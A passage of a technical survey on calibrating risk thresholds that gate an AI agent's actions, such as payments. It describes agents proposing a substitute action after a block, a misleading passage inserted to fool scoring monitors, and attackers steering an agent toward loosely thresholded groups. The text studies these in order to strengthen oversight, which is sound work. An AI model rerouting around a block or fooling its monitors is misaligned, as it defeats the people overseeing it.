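If a group has cases but none of its candidates passes, the system sends the decision to a maintenance review, which amounts to abstaining. A group with no cases gets the pooled threshold instead. Under the published formula, with the same confidence and budget, a group with between one and 51 clean cases must go to review, while one with no cases can use automatic thresholding, which it would lose after its first clean case. The risk is small in this system because every proposed change must pass validation before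 it is saved. In a payment agent, the same rule would give the most freedom to actions that nobody had labelled.

In a three-round test on 258 difficult web tasks, the system with group thresholds completed 38.3% of tasks by the last round, and 3.3% of its updates or repairs caused regressions. With loose fixed thresholds, it completed 27.1% of tasks, and 22.0% of updates or repairs caused regressions. The whole procedure did better than loose thresholds, but this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from shrinkage.

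### Groups that overlap

Some actions belong to groups that are not nested in a tree. A payment can be both to a new payee and in a foreign currency, and the two groups may have different thresholds. Using the stricter threshold is safe but can cause unnecessary abstentions. Splitting the data into every combination of properties leaves very small groups.

*Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu, 2023) instead combines the groups' rules into one. It builds an ordinary conformal rule for each group, then gives all the rules and a fresh set of labelled cases to a multi-group learning algorithm. The algorithm produces a single rule that, in every group, misses the true answer at most slightly more often than the best of the original rules does there.

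The guarantee covers every group at once, with probability at least 1−δ, and needs no assumption that groups are similar. The miss rate in group g can exceed the budget by two amounts. One comes from the group's original conformal rule:

√(ln(2G/δ) / (2n_g)),

where G is the number of groups and n_g is the group's number of calibration cases. With the office agent's four groups and δ at 0.05, this is 3.6 percentage points for all 2,000 actions, 8 for the 400 external writes, 21 for the 60 payments and 56 for the eight payments to new payees. This formula is cruder than the exact Beta distribution, but it shows how quickly the guarantee weakens in small groups.

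The other amount comes from combining the rules and is proportional to √(ln(G²/δ)/m_g), where G is the number of groups and m_g is the number of fresh cases in the group. If m_g stays the same, going from four groups to 100 increases this error by only about 45%. Cutting m_g to a quarter doubles it. An operator can therefore protect many overlapping groups, as long as each is large.

Deng and colleagues also give an algorithm for nested groups, such as those in the office agent's hierarchy. The algorithm produces a decision tree, which is simpler than the combined rule, and has a better error bound than some earlier algorithms.

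The theorem does not limit the size of the prediction sets, so an agent that always abstains would satisfy it. The method can lead to abstention, but it has no separate test for whether a group is too small.

### A new group with a few cases

The last kind of borrowing is for a group that has only just appeared, such as a new hospital or customer. Hierarchical conformal prediction treats the new group as one more draw from a population of groups. Each calibration group gets the same total weight, divided equally among its cases, so a group with 1,000 cases counts no more than one with 20. The new group gets the same weight, but its scores are unknown, so the method sets them to infinity. As a result, at a 5% budget, the threshold is finite only with at least 19 calibration groups.

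This method can't use cases that the new group already has. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, proposed a version that can:

1. Select reference groups that have more cases than the new group has so far.
2. Pick one of them at random as a "donor". Pretend that the new group will eventually have as many cases as the donor, and leave the donor's data out of the calibration.
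3. Train a general predictor on the groups not selected. In the new group and each calibration group, average a few early cases and combine this local average with the general prediction.
4. Calibrate on the remaining cases, with equal weight for each group. Set the new group's missing scores to infinity.

If S is the number of selected groups including the donor, N is the donor's size and m is the number of cases from the new group, the infinite scores have a total weight of

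(N − m) / (S × (N − ⌊m/2⌋)).

The threshold is finite if this weight is at most α. In their simulation, the researchers selected ten of 20 reference groups, each with 21 cases. At a 5% budget, the new group then needs 14 cases of its own.

The table gives average interval widths from the simulation and from US census data on income. In the income test, the groups were areas of California, and the task was to predict the annual income of one additional recent immigrant working full time, using data from 20 other areas.

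| Cases from the new group | Simulation, 5% budget | Simulation, 10% budget | Income, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, any number | infinite | 33.5 | $531,000 |
| 0 | infinite | 34.2 | $523,000 |
| 5 | infinite | 27.5 | $316,000 |
| 10 | infinite | 21.2 | $248,000 |
| 15 | 21.3 | 17.5 | $201,000 |
| 20 | 15.8 | 13.6 | $175,000 |

Most of the improvement comes from the score. Without the local average, the simulated interval at a 10% budget was still 26.7 wide with 20 cases. In the income test, coverage fell from 98.3% to 93.8% as the intervals shrank, but stayed above the 90% target. Using the new area's data alone gave infinite intervals with 15 or fewer cases and an average width of $211,000 with 20, though an interval of $175,000 is still too wide to be much use for estimating a person's income.

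The guarantee holds on average across possible new groups, so coverage can be lower for an unusual group. It requires the new group to be exchangeable with the reference groups, and a group's size must be independent of its distribution. Mallick and colleagues acknowledge that this is only approximately true of the income data. Their sensitivity tests suggest that moderate violations may do little harm, but the formal guarantee no longer applies. When there are too few data, the threshold is infinite and the agent should abstain.

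Payments to new payees do not fit these assumptions if the reference groups are other kinds of action. The company singled them out because they are rare and risky, so they are not a random draw from its kinds of action. Their small number may well also be associated with a higher error rate.

The method would suit a vendor that supplies the same agent to many offices. Suppose 20 offices each have 21 labelled payments to new payees, and a new office has eight. If the scoring model was trained elsewhere, the vendor can use all 20 offices for calibration. The infinite scores then have a weight of 13/(20 × 17), or 3.8%. This is below the 5% budget, so the threshold is finite, even though the new office's eight payments would be too few to set a finite threshold. The borrowed cases are the same kind of payment, made in other offices, but the 5% limit holds only on average over new offices, so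 an office whose suppliers are unusually easy to impersonate could still have a higher error rate.

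## When the agent's own choices decide the group

A case counts as a payment only because the agent chose to pay, when it might have sent an email instead. Most of the methods so far treat an action's group as a fixed property of the case, but the company can change which cases become payments by changing the agent, a threshold or what happens after a block.

Suppose the payments threshold lets through two errors among the office agent's 60 labelled payments. The company then tightens the threshold for purchase orders, which the agent submits through online forms. When the system blocks an order, the agent proposes to finish the task by paying the supplier directly. The next month might look like this.

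| | Payments proposed | Wrong payments executed | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payments | 60 | 2 | 3.3% |
| Payments replacing blocked orders | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All payments | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |

The payments group now exceeds its 5% budget because a stricter threshold for another kind of action pushed riskier cases into payments. The payments threshold, the scoring model and the safety of ordinary payments have not changed. Rahman and colleagues show that a group's certificate weakens by at most the total variation distance between its old and new cases, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. Here a quarter of the payments are of a new kind, so the distance could be 0.25, which would raise the guaranteed limit from 5% to 30%.

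The company could recalibrate on the new payments, but the new threshold would block different payments, and the agent might change its proposals again. The company needs a threshold that is valid for the payments the agent proposes once that threshold is in use. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) looks for the loosest such threshold.

Mahrous (2026) proved in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* that this is not always possible. Whether it is possible depends on L, which measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the predictor. If L is above 1, no method can guarantee both valid coverage and useful prediction sets for every problem of this kind. If L is below 1, the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to 1/(1−L)², so L = 0.5 multiplies it by about four and L = 0.9 by about 100.

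### When the threshold decides who is in the group

A group can depend on the threshold even if the outside world doesn't react. Baghi's *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* studies systems where this can happen. They start with some of their inputs and can acquire more before answering. The group is the set of inputs the system holds when it stops, which Baghi calls the terminal pattern. The office agent's equivalent would be "payments proposed after checking the contract".

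The difficulty arises if the system uses the calibrated threshold to decide when to stop. In an extreme example from Baghi, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the calibration data give a threshold near 0.9. The system puts every case above the threshold in a special group, then accepts only cases in that group that are at or below the same threshold. No case can pass, so the group's coverage is zero. Group-conditional calibration would have given at least 90% coverage in any group fixed in advance.

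The effect on real data was much smaller. When the stopping rule used the threshold, coverage on one dataset fell from 90.1% to 88.8%. In a simulation, coverage fell to 84% when the model was confidently wrong on 10% of cases with missing inputs, and to 45% when it was confidently wrong on half of them. Baghi stresses that a stopping rule that uses the threshold isn't always unsafe.

The simpler fix is to keep the threshold out of the stopping rule. Baghi's system, RouteCert, fills in the missing inputs with several plausible sets of values and checks whether the predicted answer changes. If it does, the system acquires the inputs most likely to settle the answer relative to their cost. It uses the pattern's threshold only after it has stopped. The researcher runs every calibration case through the same procedure, so the pattern depends only on the case and ordinary group-conditional calibration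 applies.

### Certifying every policy in every group

The second repair allows the stopping rule to use a threshold, but certifies complete policies:

1. Fix a list of policies before looking at the certification data. Each policy specifies what to buy, when to stop and when to answer. For example, three policies might use confidence cutoffs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.
2. Run every certification case through every policy.
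3. For each pair of policy and pattern, test whether the error rate among answered cases is within budget. Correct for the number of pairs.
4. Choose any policy, even on the basis of the same data, and let it answer only at the patterns where it passed.

All the pairs that passed are then within budget at once, with probability at least 1−δ.

At a pattern where its policy failed, the system must decline to answer rather than acquire more inputs and continue. Suppose a policy stops early on 50 cases and gets them all wrong, while 100 others continue to a second pattern, which passes because the policy's answers there are always right. If the system then sends the 50 cases there too, up to a third of the answers at the second pattern could be wrong. The purchase orders that became payments caused the same problem. A policy that continues is allowed, but it needs its own certificate.

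The table shows how many error-free answered cases a pattern needs when δ is 0.1 and there are 20 policies and eight patterns. Fixed-order testing is the method described earlier, applied to policies instead of thresholds.

| What the certificate covers | 10% budget | 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| One policy at one pattern | 22 | 45 |
| All pairs, fixed-order testing | 42 | 86 |
| All pairs, general correction | 71 | 144 |

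Adding every version of the policies that continues at some patterns would require another 53 cases at the 10% budget. With α and δ both at 0.05, each of the office agent's four groups already needs 86 cases. Testing 20 policies in a fixed order doesn't increase that number, but the general correction raises it to 144.

### Results on CMU-MOSEI

CMU-MOSEI is a collection of video clips of people speaking, with text, audio and images. Baghi compared one pooled threshold with a separate threshold for each pattern, using a 10% budget.

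| Threshold | Clips answered | Error rate in the worst pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 34.2% | 14.5% |
| Per pattern, each with its own δ | 35.0% | 3.4% |
| Per pattern, sharing δ | 30.5% | 2.4% |

Separate thresholds protected the worst pattern while reducing participation only slightly. The system answered 99% of clips when it had every input, about 35% when only audio or only images were missing, and none when the text was missing. Sharing δ reduced participation much more on a smaller dataset from body-worn sensors, from 36.2% to 1.4%.

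An "error" here means a disagreement with a model that sees all the inputs, and that model is right only about half the time. The results therefore show that the answers are stable, but not that they are correct. When Baghi calibrated against the true labels, the system answered no clips.

She also tested stopping rules that use a calibrated cutoff, this time letting the system acquire every missing input. Choosing cutoffs by their observed error rate put at least one pattern over budget in all 50 random splits. Testing the cutoffs one by one reduced this to 12% of splits, and certifying all pairs reduced it to zero. With fixed-order testing, the certified system answered 93.8% of clips. RouteCert's simpler approach answered 96.9%, but at least one pattern was over budget in 8% of splits because each pattern had its own δ.

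Even when every group that a policy creates is certified, errors may still be frequent in another important group. In a test on heart recordings, the system could answer after reading one, two or eight signals, and all three stages passed certification. It answered for 71.2% of patients and disagreed with the cardiologist in 7.4% of those cases. But about a third of its answers for patients with a heart attack diagnosis were wrong.

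### A guarantee for each action taken

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, define the groups directly by the system's actions. For each action a, they require that

P(the action's benefit is at least the promised level | the system chose a) ≥ 1 − α.

The system makes a prediction set of possible diagnoses, then takes the action with the best worst-case result over that set. The main experiment uses chest X-rays and the following benefits.

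| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains only COVID-19, the system chooses quarantine. If a looser threshold adds pneumonia to the set, the worst result is 3 for quarantine and 7 for more tests, so the system chooses more tests. The threshold for quarantine therefore changes which patients are quarantined, and it should be calibrated on those same patients.

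Their algorithm, AC-RAC, finds the thresholds and actions together:

1. Give each action its own threshold. For each patient, action and diagnosis, compute the threshold at which the diagnosis would enter the set.
2. For a new patient, try each possible diagnosis in turn. Add the patient to the calibration data as if that diagnosis were true.
3. Search for the thresholds that minimise pinball loss, a loss function whose minimum is at a chosen quantile. Recompute every patient's action as the thresholds change.
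4. Keep the diagnosis if it belongs to the patient's set at those thresholds.
5. Choose the action with the best worst result over the diagnoses kept.

Because the search includes the new patient, old and new cases influence the thresholds in the same way. The next table compares AC-RAC with a method that guarantees only overall coverage, both at a 5% budget.

| | AC-RAC | Overall guarantee only |
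|---|---|---|
| No action | 4.9% | 30.9% |
| Antibiotics | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Quarantine | 2.7% | 0% |
| More tests | 91.3% | 68.4% |
| Critical errors | 0.35% | 3.99% |

Zhu and colleagues argue that the improvement doesn't come from excessive caution, because the average set grew only from 3.25 to 3.37 of the four diagnoses. But the share of patients sent for more tests rose from 68% to 91%, which probably explains much of the fall in critical errors. Ordering more tests is a safe default here, since its benefit is at least 4 whatever the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that cases near the boundary between a specialised action and a default may get the default. In a second experiment, on movie recommendations, the default was to recommend nothing, and the method kept miscoverage within budget for both actions.

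### What happens to rarely chosen actions

The theorem promises average coverage of at least 1−α for every action, however rare. It also gives an upper limit, which exceeds 1−α by

number of actions / ((n + 1) × probability of choosing the action).

With about 2,100 calibration images, this excess is 0.2 percentage points for more tests and about seven points for quarantine. Coverage can exceed 95% by at most five points, so the limit does not stop the method from being as cautious as possible about quarantine. By the usual conformal count, an action chosen for fewer than 19 calibration patients would need a set containing every diagnosis, so in practice the system would order more tests instead of taking the rare action.

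The proof also does not show that the action used to group patients always matches the action the system chooses. It bounds errors in groups defined by the action that follows from thresholds computed with each patient's true diagnosis, but the system chooses its action from a set that combines results from different thresholds, one for each candidate diagnosis. This gap matters most for rare actions, because one extra patient barely moves the threshold for a common action but could move it a lot for a rare one.

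Zhu and colleagues also tested what happens when an action becomes rare in the calibration data. AC-RAC's coverage for that action was 92.7% when the action made up 5.3% of the data and 93.4% when it made up 0.1%. Both figures are below the 95% target but above the 87.1% achieved by the method with only an overall guarantee. At 0.1%, there would be only about two calibration cases for the action, too few for any useful 95% threshold. The sets should therefore have become larger, but their average size stayed at about 3.35.

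One possible reason is that each step of the search changes an action's threshold in proportion to how often the action occurs, so 300 steps may hardly move the threshold of a very rare action. An operator should therefore add an explicit minimum count, below which the system takes the default action.

### Calibrating on the cases that passed earlier checks

Groups also depend on earlier decisions when a system sets several limits in sequence. Yang and colleagues (October 2026) study a company that sets stock levels at successive warehouses. Each later level matters only in periods when the earlier levels met demand, so the company should calibrate it on those periods alone.

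Reusing the same calibration cases at every stage can break the guarantee, so Yang and colleagues use a fresh batch for each stage. They set the first threshold on the first batch, remove the cases in the second batch that fail it, and set the second threshold on those that pass. Because the second batch wasn't used to set the first threshold, its passing cases are exchangeable with a new case that also passes. This remains true if the company refits its scoring model on earlier batches.

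The targets multiply, so two stages at 90% guarantee that 81% of new cases pass both. To keep total failures within 5%, each of two stages needs a target of about 97.5%, which requires at least 39 survivors for a finite threshold. The two stages together need about 79 cases, while a single stage needs 19. In a simulation with ten stages and 300 cases, 33 of 50 runs produced at least one infinite threshold. The coverage calculation counts a stage with an infinite threshold as a success, but such a threshold gives the company no stock level it could order.

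The group-conditional version gives the same guarantee within any group fixed in advance, if the system can identify the group before it acts. The system may also use earlier batches to divide the group further. But every stage needs enough survivors from each group, so rare groups run out of data sooner. Two checks on payments to new payees would require about 79 labelled examples of such payments, but the office agent has eight.

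The table compares the methods at a 5% budget. The first three rows assume δ = 0.05 where it applies.

| Method | Main condition | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baghi, stopping rule ignores thresholds | Every case goes through the same procedure | 19 per group on average, or 59 error-free answers for one group at δ |
| Baghi, all pairs certified | List of policies fixed in advance; system declines where a policy failed | 86 or 144 error-free answers per group, with four groups and 20 policies |
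| Zhu and colleagues | Finite list of actions; thresholds recomputed for each new case | No stated minimum; the usual count gives 19 per action |
| Yang and colleagues, two stages | Independent cases; fresh batch at each stage | About 79 per group on average |

### When blocking changes the next proposal

All these methods need records that can show what each policy would have done. They also assume that a threshold doesn't change which cases arrive, which is false if the agent reacts to being blocked. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that data from an agent running without a gate, however plentiful, cannot determine how it will behave with one.

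The proof uses two agents that act identically when no gate blocks them, and whose actions receive identical risk scores. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Records collected without the gate can't be used to tell the two apart, yet the second agent needs more intervention to stay safe. A company therefore has to test the agent with the gate switched on, and must still label the proposals that the gate blocks.

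Ray ran such a test with an agent under attack, using 949 episodes per condition.

| | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Strict gate | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |
| Lenient gate | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |

In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the gate. The lenient gate prevented 29, and 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray takes these new successes as proof that blocking changes the agent's behaviour. If the agent's output varies between runs, chance could explain some of the new successes, and repeating the ungated runs would show how many.

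If blocking an action can cause new errors, a stricter threshold may increase the total errors in an episode, so the ordinary risk-control rule no longer applies to that total. One way to limit the problem is to stop the agent after a block and hand the task to a person, so the agent can't propose a substitute.

### If an adversary can influence the action

Ray also studies certificates that limit the share of violations a gate lets through. For an episode of H steps, the method calibrates each step to a budget of δ/H, which keeps the probability of an unsafe episode within δ on average. With ten steps and δ at 5%, each step has a budget of 0.5%, so the method needs at least 199 labelled violations and blocks everything if it has fewer.

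This happened in Ray's test of 23 scoring models at a 5% budget with a single step. All 23 blocked everything. The data contained 35 violations split into two halves, so each calibration half had 17 or 18, and any scoring model would have blocked everything with fewer than 19.

An attacker who can alter what the scoring model reads weakens the certificate further. If the attacker can raise the share of missed violations by at most η at any threshold, the bound on unsafe episodes becomes δ + Hη. With ten steps (H = 10), δ at 5% and η at two percentage points, the bound is 25%. The company can compensate by calibrating more strictly, but only if it has verified that η is below δ/H. Known attacks give only a lower limit on η. In Ray's test at one fixed threshold, adding a short misleading passage to the text raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 scoring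 models.

Ray's bound assumes that the proposed action stays the same. If an attacker can also influence which action the agent proposes, the pooled certificate fails first. If the error rate for payments to new payees is at its 37.5% limit, an attacker who raises their share from 13% to half of all payments pushes the overall error rate to nearly 19%, even if each kind of payment is no riskier than before.

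Separate thresholds still work when the mix of groups changes, as long as the cases within each group stay the same. But an attacker may discover which group happened to get a loose threshold and steer the agent towards it. An average guarantee for each group doesn't cover this, so the company needs a certificate that holds for all groups at once. That certificate also fails if the attacker changes the cases within a group, for example by making wrong payments look more trustworthy. Rahman and colleagues' thresholds held up under several attacks, but those results don't guarantee protection against new ones.

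Rules based on facts that software can check exactly need no assumption about how cases arise. Ray shows that a gate can enforce a daily transfer limit, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access, against every possible sequence of proposals. It can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because it can't take back a payment if the confirmation never comes. The gate can enforce a rule that a person must approve every payment to a new payee, provided the company's list of known payees is correct and an attacker can't change it.
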